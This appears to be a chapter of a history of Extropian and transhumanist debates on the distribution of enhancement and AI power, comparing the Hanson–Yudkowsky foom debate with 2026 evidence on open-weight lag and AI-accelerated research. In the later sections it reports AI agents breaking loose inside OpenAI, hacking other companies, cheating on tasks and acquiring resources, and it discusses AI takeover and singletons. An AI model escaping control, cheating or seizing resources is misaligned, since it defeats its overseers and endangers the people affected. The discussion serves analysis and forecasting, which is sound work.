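The association's *Transhumanist FAQ*, a different document from the Extropy Institute's FAQ of the same name, came closer to the question of power with an entry on whether new technologies would benefit only the rich and powerful. Bostrom (1998) posted a draft answer to the Extropians list on July 25. He wrote that new technologies, like experimental medical procedures, usually start out expensive and get cheaper. McCluskey found this too abstract and suggested naming companies that sell to tens or hundreds of millions of people, such as Intel and Coke. Kathryn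 Aegis, another of the main contributors, proposed a sentence supporting technology that benefits all humans, "not just those who seek to gain power by means of force". A shorter FAQ that list members were discussing at the time gave "Nobody knows" as the answer to the question about the rich.

The 1999 version kept Bostrom's point about falling prices but conceded that if a technology for amplifying intelligence were at first so expensive that only the richest could afford it, they would become smarter and make even more money. It argued that a ban would be misguided, and that a society that found the inequality unacceptable should redistribute more wealth through taxes and free services. It suggested that social security might cover genetic enhancements.

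Falling prices are enough if they let poorer people afford each enhancement before the next one appears. In a made-up example, one family earns twice as much as another, and each new enhancement adds 20 percent to the income of whoever has it. If only the richer family can ever afford enhancements, after five of them it earns about five times as much as the other. If the poorer family gets each enhancement before the next one comes out, the richer family never earns more than 2.4 times as much.

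The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil expected the price of enhancements to fall very fast. In *Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity*, he told a worried reader, Joseph Ting, that the price of information technology falls by about half every year. By the time a technology works well, he wrote, it is almost free. At that rate, the price of a $100,000 enhancement would fall to $1,000 in under seven years. With a 90 percent subsidy, buyers would pay $1,000 after a little over three years. Public money would therefore give them access at that price about three years sooner, which could matter a lot if new enhancements appear every five years but very little if they appear every month.

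In *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier worried that the ultra-rich might become a different species within a few decades, before prices fell. They could have their children made more intelligent and more joyous, and perhaps even more capable of empathy, though only toward other wealthy people.

### Hughes's case for democratic control

Hughes thought the FAQ relied on a trickle-down theory before making what he called a "startling" admission. He argued that people will support bans on the new technologies if they believe that only an elite will get them or that nobody is checking whether they are safe. In his view, libertarian transhumanists could not reassure the public because they were committed only to individual liberty and had little interest in solidarity between enhanced and unenhanced people.

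Hughes accused the extropians of welcoming this division. In his view, the Singularity appealed to libertarians because it required no collective action and would elevate a technically skilled elite while probably wiping out everyone else. He quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom he described as an Extropy Institute board member, as telling a critic that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Hughes also wrote that extropians generally dismissed talk of catastrophe. The list archives contradict this, since Sandberg, Yudkowsky and den Otter had all argued there at length about how everyone might die.

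Hughes argued that governments could remove the public's reasons for wanting to ban the technologies by ensuring that they were safe, effective and fairly distributed. Unions are less likely to resist automation if their members can expect retraining and a safety net. People would accept expensive life-extension treatments more readily if the state subsidized them. He admitted that regulation would slow innovation at first, but expected it to help in the long run.

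He turned to Warren Wagar's *A Short History of the Future* (1989), an imaginary history of the next two centuries, for a model of public provision. Wagar's world government weighs the drawbacks and benefits of each genetic enhancement before it bans, permits or subsidizes it. It introduces enhancements slowly enough for most of humanity to advance together.

Hughes also looked at proposals for a guaranteed income, including one by Damien Broderick, the Australian writer who had discussed the Sysop with Yudkowsky. Broderick called such an income an inheritance. He reasoned that a company that replaces its workers with robots depends on the labor of all the earlier generations who built the economy that made the robots possible, so their descendants are owed a share. This income would address the main objection to Hanson's market, which had no place for people who owned nothing when wages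 collapsed, but it would still require a government able to collect from the robots' owners.

Hughes developed his position in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) and summarized it in a 2005 lecture, printed in *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* (2006). He wanted citizenship to depend on being a person rather than on being human, and defined a person as a being with a sense of self and interests that last over time. Uploads, AIs and some apes could then belong to the same political community as everyone else. He also wanted people in countries as poor as Somalia to have access to the technologies.

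His claim that democracy makes technology safer is less developed than his claim that it makes technology acceptable. He pointed out that democracies with mixed economies and public welfare have the highest living standards on record, the strongest traditions of accountable government, and the best treatment of minorities. That is good evidence of how such states handle familiar products, which regulators can test and withdraw, but weak evidence of how they would handle a product that could resist being withdrawn. Voters may also trust a regulator who has missed the main danger, so they can be reassured about a technology that isn't safe.

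Hughes supported his picture of the extropians with a poll of their mailing list from February and March 2002, for which he gives no sample size. Libertarians and anarchists made up 56 percent of respondents, while 18 percent were liberals or leftists in the American sense and 5 percent were conservatives or moderates. More than 80 percent were male, and 58 percent were between 16 and 30. The incomes fit his talk of an elite less well. Although 24 percent earned $100,000 or more, 30 percent earned less than $10,000, many of them presumably students.

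The WTA had about 1,500 basic members in 2002 and about 3,000 in 2005. In his lecture, Hughes mentioned a survey that found libertarians, conservatives, Democrats and communists among them. He gave no percentages, so it is unclear whether most members shared his politics.

### From "spontaneous order" to "open society"

While Bostrom and his collaborators were writing the WTA's documents, Max More was revising the Extropian Principles. Hughes thought the new version dated from 2000 and was partly a response to the growing number of transhumanists who were not libertarians. But the text has a copyright date of 1998, and More gave his reasons for the revision in posts that autumn.

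In 1996 More decided to drop spontaneous order as a principle, and complained that hardly anyone without a background in theory understood the term at first sight. He planned to replace it with "self-ownership", which he said would include free markets. But the first draft of version 3.0, which he posted on September 4, 1998, kept spontaneous order and endorsed markets more strongly than before. Dan Fabulich, a list member, objected that capitalism was a great idea but not necessarily the best one. More replied that support for markets clearly set extropians apart from other transhumanists and that he did not want to lose that distinction.

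A month later More had changed his mind. J. Maxwell Legg, another member, favored an economy without money, in which decentralized computer networks would allocate goods. On October 11 More wrote that such a system would be perfectly compatible with the Principles if it could be made to work. He still thought markets were usually the best arrangement, but no longer wanted to make them essential. He wanted to exclude any centralized, authoritarian system that prevented experiments, such as a "Stalinist transhumanism". Ten days later he announced that "Open Society" had replaced "Spontaneous Order".

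Legg then complained about a sentence that credited "the market price system" with encouraging conservation and innovation. More still believed the sentence but offered to make it more inclusive, and the final text credits "an effective economic system" instead. None of these posts mentions the WTA. More knew its draft documents and may have had them in mind, but the pressure he acknowledged came from members of his own list.

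The two versions also differ on government. In 1995 More wrote that society was evolving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" toward power shared among independent agents. The 1998 principle does not mention leaving democracy behind. It favors the rule of law and opposes "dangerous concentrations of coercive power", which is the closest the Principles come to addressing who might rule after a Singularity.

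More also changed his argument against planners. In the older text, he denied that any group of experts could understand and control an economy and society. In the newer one, he denied that experts could understand and control an economy and society "composed of other individuals like themselves". Whether or not he intended it, the added words limit Hayek's argument to planners who are no smarter than the people they plan for. The Principles then contain no argument that a superintelligence would plan badly, only an objection to its use of coercion.

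More did not accept Hughes's program. The Extropy Institute's FAQ said that "democratic transhumanists" were sometimes socialists who used "democracy" to mean imposing their own idea of equality through government power. It called democracy in the ordinary sense "one important way" to achieve an open society, and said extropians could support government funding of basic research or of services that markets would provide poorly. More reposted this answer in June 2004 during an argument that had spread from the WTA's own list. The answer is unfair to Hughes, who wanted to offer people enhancements, not make them equal by force. The two still disagreed, because Hughes would have funded the offer with taxes, which are compulsory.

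The same FAQ includes a question about how the poor and disabled would fit into a transhumanist future, but no answer. Many of its other questions are also unanswered, so the gap may mean only that nobody finished the document. In April 1998 a list member had argued that no nation was ever likely to have a "Department of Transhuman Development", because change would be too fast and too varied, and had relied on falling prices instead.

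### Joy's ban and the replies to it

In April 2000, *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief technologist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and intelligent robots because, as Hughes summarizes the essay, all of them might copy themselves. An engineered plague, unlike a gun, can spread without further help from its maker. Joy wanted a worldwide ban on these technologies and on research into them, which he called relinquishment.

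More replied in the essay *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* that a ban would not work because less scrupulous developers would carry on. He argued that it would also be wrong, because people would go on dying of aging and disease that the technologies might have cured. He later generalized this into the "proactionary" principle, which requires regulators to count the harm done by restricting a technology as well as the harm the technology might do. His wife, the artist Natasha Vita-More, announced a political action group in 2001 to oppose Joy, Greenpeace and other critics of technology. Hughes saw no evidence that the group existed beyond its press release.

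More's practical objection, that unscrupulous developers will carry on regardless, is much the same as Drexler's and Vinge's. But if he is right, those developers may also get there first, and an open society needs some way to stop them. More's rule allows force only against people who violate others' rights, and it is less clear whether it applies to someone who is merely building the means to do so.

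Hughes wanted to regulate the technologies that Joy wanted to ban. Regulation would preserve their medical benefits, but regulators would still have to catch the hacker in the basement whom Drexler described. Honest researchers would have less reason to hide than under a ban, because they could continue their work legally.

### Hibbard and the Singularity Institute

Hughes was writing mainly about enhancements for people. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin applied a similar argument to superintelligent machines in his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003). He thought the Singularity Institute (SIAI) made a fundamental error by ignoring politics.

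In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". He had also argued that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to make a machine Friendly. Hibbard replied that the researchers would not be the ones to decide. Individuals might have the crucial ideas, but wealthy organizations would buy those ideas, hire the people who had them or read their published papers. Governments might seize the ideas, as he said they had done with cryptography research in the 1970s. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on $5 billion computers rather than a researcher's $5,000 desktop.

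Hibbard expected a corporation to build an AI that valued profit, and a government to build one that valued political and military power. He thought the most dangerous machines would be those able to form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people. He believed that only a strong public movement could make governments force these organizations to protect everyone's interests, and that an agency would have to monitor development and enforce the rules. His forecast of who would own the machines has proved much more accurate than the fear of a lone programmer, since large companies came to own the most capable systems.

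Hibbard also found the institute's technical standards too vague to restrain anyone. Its guidelines relied on words such as "good" and "mistaken" and left programmers or the AI to interpret them. Its definition of friendliness required detailed knowledge of most human minds, which only a superintelligence could have. Until an AI reached that level, it would learn from whatever values its builders had chosen.

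The institute responded by asking Hibbard to draft an enforceable regulation, and he did. The request was fair, because an inspector also needs to know what counts as a safe machine. Hibbard himself proposed training machines to value human happiness, which they would learn to recognize from people's faces, voices and body language. This proposal is clearly vulnerable to Yudkowsky's warning about tiny smiling faces. In the discussion afterward, one defender of the guidelines wrote that they concerned minds that derive their own values, and Hibbard answered that values can only come from other values.

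Hibbard's politics also had a difficulty, because he relied on government to regulate dangerous AIs while listing governments among the organizations that would build them. He was counting on voters to keep the regulator honest, as they had helped to do with cars and household chemicals. But AI, unlike those products, might help a government do without its voters. Hibbard thought the institute's members despised the public, and they reminded him of the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s. Goertzel suggested that the two sides were divided over how quickly the Singularity would develop. A public movement has time to form if it takes decades, but the values of a few programmers may be all that counts if it takes a weekend.

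### Carrico's charge of distraction

Dale Carrico, an American rhetorician, shared Hughes's concern for equality but came to reject the whole subject of superintelligence. In *Who Benefits When?* (2004), he agreed with the journalist Annalee Newitz that longer life is good only if everybody has equal access to it. He thought letting a few people go first had one benefit, because they would serve as "lab rats" for the rest.

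Carrico later attacked what he called "Superlative" talk about immortality, limitless wealth and godlike machines. He argued that it drew attention away from problems people could address now and treated political questions as if engineers could settle them. A reader who called himself "Utilitarian" listed ten of these charges in the comments on Carrico's blog and answered each one.

Utilitarian conceded that nanotechnology enthusiasts paid too little attention to politics and that some AI researchers had been making bad forecasts for years. But he put more weight on the distant future than Carrico did, and he thought published research might persuade later corporate or military projects to take safety seriously. Another commenter quoted Bertrand Russell's advice to act only on what is probably true when a mistake would be disastrous. Utilitarian replied that this would also rule out most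 political activity, because one person's chance of changing a policy is nearer to one in 100,000 than to one in two.

His reply shows that a small chance of success is no reason to ignore a problem, but it doesn't show which of many unlikely dangers deserves attention. The other commenter gave a good example of how badly people could judge that. He recalled that in 2004 a member of the SL4 list had scolded himself for almost destroying the world the previous Christmas by trying to write an AI, and nobody on the list had seemed to find this odd. Utilitarian agreed that the real chance of destroying the world had been close to zero.

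Carrico's complaint also applies less to Hibbard than to Yudkowsky, because Hibbard wanted a mass movement, a regulator and limits on corporate power, all of which are matters of present-day politics.

### Could public provision keep up with a sudden lead?

In his lecture, Hughes remarked, perhaps jokingly, that the Singularity would make politics irrelevant in 2043. He wanted everyone to have equal access to enhancement before then, to give the best chance of avoiding an unequal result when "all the cards are thrown up in the air".

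Equality beforehand would help if many people then advanced together, since nobody would begin far behind. It would help much less if a single project took off. A million equally enhanced citizens would still be outside the laboratory, although they might supervise it better and might include more people able to build a rival. By Hughes's account, knights meant to use the crossbow against peasants, who then turned it on the knights and found it even more effective. His example depends on the peasants getting crossbows while there was still time to use them.

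The earlier model of a leader and a follower can give a rough estimate of how his remedies would affect the lead. The lasting lead is 1 + (a − b)/d, where a and b are the leader's and the follower's own growth rates and d is the catch-up rate. Subsidies and public clinics raise d. Wagar's government also lowers a, because it holds back new enhancements until most people can have them. The table starts with b and d both at 0.10.

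| Policy | Lasting lead if a is 0.30 | Lasting lead if a is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 3 times | 100 times |
| Public provision doubles the catch-up rate | 2 times | About 50 times |
| A regulator holds the leader's growth to 0.20 | 2 times | 2 times |

If enhancements spread over decades, providing them to everyone works as well as restraining the leader, and is far easier to accept in a free society. If one project takes a sudden lead, provision still leaves it about fifty times ahead, and only restraint keeps the two sides close. Restraint would require a regulator that could find the project before it took off and was strong enough to slow it down, in every country where someone might try. Wagar could assume such a regulator because the future he imagined had a world government. Hughes was relying mostly on existing states, but he told his audience in 2005 that states and regulators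 might be "on their way out".

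## One project or the whole economy? Hanson against Yudkowsky in 2008, and the evidence since

Hughes's remedies would do little if one project suddenly took the lead, and Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed since 1998 about whether that could happen. In November 2008 they resumed the argument on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts, along with guest contributions from James Miller and Carl Shulman. They used "foom" to mean an AI very rapidly improving its own abilities.

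### A company that keeps its tools to itself

Hanson began by asking readers to imagine that a company called UberTool wanted them to invest. UberTool would develop tools that helped improve one another. Better chips, for instance, run design software faster, and better design software helps engineers make better chips. The company would sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements secret until its costs were low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade anyone that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He counted at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

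Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals a working mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding a few years later, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

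Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could never have taken over the world, but he thought this was because the feedback had been too weak. He compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, which keeps going only if each splitting atom sets off at least one more on average. If a tool makes a team 50 percent more productive, and this leads to another 10 percent and then another 1 percent, the team ends up about 67 percent more productive and stops there. That is too little to compete with an outside world that has a thousand times as many brains. Most of the team's technology also comes from that outside world. If the team creates only 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent improvement in its own work adds half a percent to the total. Yudkowsky thought a tool that was itself a mind would be different, because it could take over more and more of the work outsiders had been doing.

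Hanson also listed factors, eventually fifteen, that determine how far ahead the best competitor finishes. A lead grows if earlier wins make later ones easier or if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and it shrinks if competitors buy from each other or can learn each other's methods. Hanson thought farming and industry had spread fairly evenly mainly because information had become harder to keep secret. Yudkowsky accepted every factor in the original list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. By this point the two largely shared a theory but disagreed about which parts would matter most for AI.

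### Could a project stop needing everyone else?

In "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky started with nanotechnology, which he considered easier to understand than AI. A software company has to buy its chips and electricity and cannot improve either. A molecular factory that made solar cells and copies of itself would need far fewer outside supplies, so its owner could keep the gains from each improvement and build on them.

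In 1999 Yudkowsky had told den Otter that one person with self-copying machines could have a complete arsenal within hours. He was now much more cautious, arguing that a group with a week's lead over a hundred rivals might cover the Earth with replicators but would still have to design the weapons or surveillance it needed to govern. Self-copying also comes in degrees, since a machine might make 90 or 99 percent of its own parts and still need a computer chip from a factory. By the time one country had machines that could copy themselves from whatever lay around them, many other countries would have machines that could do so from prepared materials, and those countries would still have their nuclear missiles. He was willing to believe that no country would ever gain a sudden military advantage this way.

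Yudkowsky was less hopeful about a world that had both nanotechnology and uploads. Suppose one country produces sane, working uploads a day before its rivals, whose uploads still suffer from seizures and memory faults. If nanocomputers run the first uploads at ten thousand times human speed, they do more than a year of work in an hour. They might use it to reach a hundred thousand times human speed, and the next hour would then give them eleven years. Their country could publish its methods, but it would have to trust that no partner was holding back a trick for running uploads ten times faster. He added that this would not happen if uploads arrived when computers could run them at only a hundredth of human speed. He did not expect this future, because he thought someone would build a hostile AI first, but he used it to argue that races become less stable as each competitor does more of its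 own manufacturing and research.

Hanson replied with extracts from his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky". He thought futurists expected too much of autarky, or economic self-sufficiency, because humans had evolved in small tribes that made nearly everything they used. People imagined independent colonies in space, yet hardly anyone wanted to build one under the sea or in Antarctica, which would be easier. Small isolated groups were becoming more capable, but small groups that traded with the world were also improving and remained far ahead. According to Hanson, anyone who expected a local Singularity was assuming that one field could advance without drawing on progress in others, and that its advances alone would be enough to take over the world.

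In the comments, Yudkowsky pointed out that an ordinary computer did its own hard calculations instead of sending them to distant specialized processors, even though sending information costs almost nothing. He admitted that this proved nothing, and the example now supports Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's, because questions to leading AI models usually go to distant data centers full of specialized chips.

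Hanson also distinguished automation from self-sufficiency. Each group might automate one part of production and ship the results to the others, so a fully automated economy might still have no group that could manage alone. This is a good objection to treating the two as the same, but it doesn't show that the groups would stay dependent on each other if one of them could copy the others' specialists as easily as its own.

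### Loyal copies

Shulman thought governments would make a close race more dangerous. Hanson quoted him in a post titled "Total Tech Wars". Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood what was happening would leave working uploads in the hands of a private company. He thought a state with a lead could make sure its uploads were nationalists or ideologues who would watch one another. It could then use them to disarm the world's dictatorships and create a singleton.

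Copying makes this much easier than raising a loyal army. The state would need to find only a few trustworthy people, or perhaps just one, and could copy them until it had millions of researchers, soldiers and police with the same loyalties. Copies of one patriot would begin with the same aims, unlike the members of Den Otter's club, who would begin with different aims and good reasons to cheat. The copies' aims might still drift apart as they lived different lives. The state would also depend entirely on its choice of person, because copying a secret traitor would give it a million traitors.

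Hanson had forecast that people could live on their investments in a world of uploads. Shulman then argued that this would be possible only if the uploads were obedient and controllable, in which case whoever controlled them could also use them to take over the world. Hanson's argument that uploads would uphold property law for their own sake may answer this objection, but it requires many uploads with different interests. A government that filled the population with copies of a few people would have removed those differences.

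### Expecting a winner can start the fight

Hanson answered both men by arguing that belief in a decisive race could create one, and he called total war "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Any new technology benefits some people more than others, so anyone can describe it as a battle. If you think your rivals will accept nothing less than complete victory, you stop sharing with them, suppress disagreement at home and put all your resources into winning. They see this and do the same.

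He accepted that a group could become enormously rich if it made the last breakthrough in uploading when computers were already cheap. But he argued that winners in business rarely hurt many people by spending their gains. He wanted upload companies to seek profits for their shareholders and to depend on one another. He added that governments had wasted a lot of money on technological races because they overestimated the benefits of being first.

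Yudkowsky thought "total war" was far more inflammatory than anything he had written. He distinguished three kinds of technology. With some, progress is so smooth that nobody can win everything, even if nobody shares. With others, one competitor will eventually dominate if they all keep secrets, but not if they share. With the rest, someone will reach a "cliff", a discovery that gives them the option to take over however much everyone has shared. The table uses invented numbers for what one of two projects gets, depending on whether each shares its methods.

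| Technology | Both share | Only you keep secrets | Only your rival keeps secrets | Both keep secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 50 | 40 | 30 | 25 |
| Somewhat steep | 50 | 45 | 10 | 25 |
| Cliff | 50 | 80 | 10 | 25 |

If progress is smooth, you do better by sharing, no matter what your rival does. If it has a cliff, you do better by keeping secrets. Your expectations matter only when progress is somewhat steep, because you then do better by doing what you expect your rival to do. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was probably somewhat steep but that AI had cliffs. Hanson replied that anyone who considered AI far more extreme than every earlier technology needed "a damn good additional argument", and that he had not yet seen one.

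Hanson's warning still matters if a cliff is possible, because the competitors cannot be sure which row of the table applies to them. They will start an avoidable fight if they wrongly expect a cliff, but if there is one and they don't expect it, they will give their methods to someone who then takes everything.

### The option of ruling

Yudkowsky replied the next day with "Singletons Rule OK". He defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to give some local group the *option* of becoming a singleton. Whether the group took the option, and what it did next, would depend on its goals. An AI that cared only about making paperclips might get 10 units of what it wanted by trading with humans and 1,000 by seizing everything, so it would seize everything. A benevolent AI could have the same option and leave people alone.

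He found a future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent". Some of his reasons were familiar, including the torturer whom nobody can reach and Hanson's own model of settlers who burn up the resources of space as they race one another. His fallback plan was new. If no mind could improve quickly enough to take over, he wanted uploads to set up a central "Constitutional operating system" controlled by majority vote. Unlike the Sysop, which answered to nobody, this system would be accountable to its citizens, but it would also give a majority the power over minorities that had troubled a libertarian questioner in 2004.

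Hanson did not reject every singleton. He said it was not obvious that people would refuse one if they could choose what kind to have, but he was wary of the war they might have to fight to create it. When Yudkowsky asked what he would do if he knew the winner would take all, Hanson said he would fight to win or, if he could not, fight for those who most shared his values. Den Otter had reached much the same conclusion. If even Hanson would fight once he was convinced that the winner would take all, it matters a great deal whether people come to believe this without good reason.

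Miller, another contributor, suggested that Hanson and Yudkowsky were talking about different periods. Hanson meant the time after the first uploads appeared, and Yudkowsky meant the last day before an intelligence explosion and what followed it. If many years separated the periods, both men could be right.

### What each side expected

Their posts and comments contain predictions about AI that are specific enough to compare with what has happened since.

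| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| How many projects will lead? | One is likely to pull far ahead once AI improves itself | Several, because they trade and learn from each other |
| How much will they copy? | Little, because their AIs will have very different designs | A lot, through leaks and shared standards |
| What will drive progress? | A few major insights, and then the AI's own work | Thousands of small insights that many people accumulate |
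| What will the first very capable AI look like? | Possibly "a brain in a box in a basement" | Many interdependent programs, collectively much smarter than people long before one of them could pass for human in conversation |

Yudkowsky's fears did not depend entirely on a single winner. He allowed that several AIs might keep pace with each other, trade improvements and then destroy humanity by agreement. A close race therefore counts against his forecast of who would win, but it doesn't show that people would be safe.

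### How far behind are the followers?

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone with enough hardware can run the models. The time these open-weight models take to match the best closed ones is a rough measure of how quickly a lead disappears. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the first publicly available closed model to reach each major open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

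These gaps are common. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured the lag by the length of tasks that models can complete and got 4.4 months, which meant closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long.

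*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are secret, against 4 to 6 months on public ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models for tests they have seen. Even ten months is far short of a runaway lead, though it would have seemed very long to Drexler, who thought a lead of a single day might be fatal.

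These results support Hanson on the number of leading projects. No company is far ahead of the others, and Epoch AI's index has models from both Anthropic and OpenAI at the top. Yudkowsky's prediction that projects would be too different to learn from each other has been wrong for the systems built so far. Nearly all leading language models use some version of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Yudkowsky thought a general insight of this kind could put one project far ahead, but publication made it available to all of them.

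The models also need to learn from a large part of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's emphasis on what many people build up over time. But he did not expect one general program to absorb all that writing and hold a convincing conversation before software as a whole had become much smarter than people. He also called uploading the largest disruption he could foresee, while Yudkowsky correctly expected AI to arrive before uploading.

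Copying a model is also easier than learning how to make the next one. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the full recipe for the training data. Followers can use what the leader's rivals publish, but they still have to work out much of the method. They have done this within months, which suggests that the methods are hard to keep secret or not very hard to rediscover.

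### Cheaper AI and concentrated computing power

Falling costs help followers too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls each year by a factor ranging from about three on one mathematics test to a thousand at some levels of performance. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models ordinary users could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

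But the same tenfold fall would let the leader run ten times as many copies of its own model for the same money. This makes little difference while people do most of the research. Once AI can do the research, the number of researchers a company has will depend on how many chips it can use.

Those chips are much less evenly spread than the models. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the AI computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest. If both sites ran only copies of the same AI researcher, Horinger could run about 7 for every 100 at Colossus 2. This compares two sites rather than two countries, but it shows why publishing a model's weights would not make everyone equally capable.

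Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. So far the leading systems have come from data centers that cost billions, not from a box in a basement. Anthropic resembles UberTool in using its models to help build better ones, but unlike UberTool it sells its models to the public, and it could hardly pay for its computers otherwise. Hanson's picture of profit-seeking companies that depend on suppliers and customers describes the industry in 2026 well.

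Public comparisons may still understate the lead, because companies keep some of their best models to themselves. Raschka notes that they may have reached a given score privately before releasing anything. Between March and June 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). If a company uses a model for four months before releasing it, and an open model matches it four months after release, the real lag is eight months. But four companies had such models, so secrecy has not produced a single leader that outsiders can identify.

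### Is the feedback working?

The best evidence for Yudkowsky comes from inside one of these companies. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It examined internal performance data and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) summarizes the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

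The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, which may mean that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Much of the evidence also concerned tasks with clear answers. When Epoch AI tried six recent models on its own staff's work, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

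Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Hanson had named leaks as one of the main reasons to expect small leads, and a leading company was now trying to prevent them.

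A doubled pace of research leads to Yudkowsky's chain reaction only if each gain in speed produces AI that speeds up research by at least as much again. Engelbart's team could also have become twice as productive and then stopped. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She also thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company says it may be about to meet. METR was more guarded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed their early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

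Five days after METR published its estimate, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. They now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, 2027 will bring a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

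Several of their methods give similar dates, from early 2027 to mid-2028, but METR's estimate influenced the forecast most. They report that METR would not be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. If AI accounts for 80 percent of that speedup, measured in proportional terms, its contribution could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4 times. Less than three months earlier, even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of a speedup as large as 1.7 times by November was less than 4 percent. The evidence is important because it surprised people who already expected fast progress, but it also shows that their model predicted the pace of change poorly.

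Other forecasters put more weight on what AI still cannot do. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo gave more than a 50 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave about 20 percent, and his median date for full automation was 2040. They agreed that either probability was high enough to need a plan, and that antagonizing China would make a treaty harder to reach. Hanson had made a similar point about rivals who talk themselves into a war.

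### What depends on replacing researchers

All the leading projects still rely on human researchers and outside suppliers, so the close race of 2025 and 2026 belongs to the earlier of Miller's two periods. The race is good evidence for Hanson's account of that period, but it cannot show whether one project would pull ahead after AI had replaced its researchers. No one has been able to test Shulman's prediction that a state would fill its workforce with loyal copies either.

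A short lag could then leave a follower much further behind. If the leader's AI researchers worked ten times as fast, a follower 93 days behind would lack about two and a half years of progress at the present pace. The follower might reach the same point and speed up too, but it would need enough chips, and the leader would have to give it time.

Yudkowsky no longer seems to think that the winner would be a person or a company. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, whoever built it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes AI agents that had broken loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. Swarms of these agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, chose leaders, and sacrificed themselves. If many were copies of the same model, this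 is the closest example yet of the cooperation between copies that Shulman's argument depends on, although no government had asked for their loyalty. The agents did not gain lasting power. In his 2023 essay *AI Risk, Again*, Hanson still thought a sudden takeover by one self-improving system was unlikely.

Theft could also prevent the single winner Yudkowsky forecast. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. Hanson said leaks help keep competitors close together, but he was thinking mostly of ordinary commerce. A stolen recipe would give a second government the same reason to race, and the side with more chips would have a reason to finish before the other could catch up.

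## From the mailing lists to AI governance: which ideas travelled, and how

Some of the people who argued on the Extropians list later wrote books and founded institutes that AI policy still draws on. The surest sign that an idea travelled is that the same person held it both on the list and in later work. A record that a later writer read the earlier work, or met its author, is also good evidence. If two texts are only similar, their writers may have reached the idea independently or taken it from a common source.

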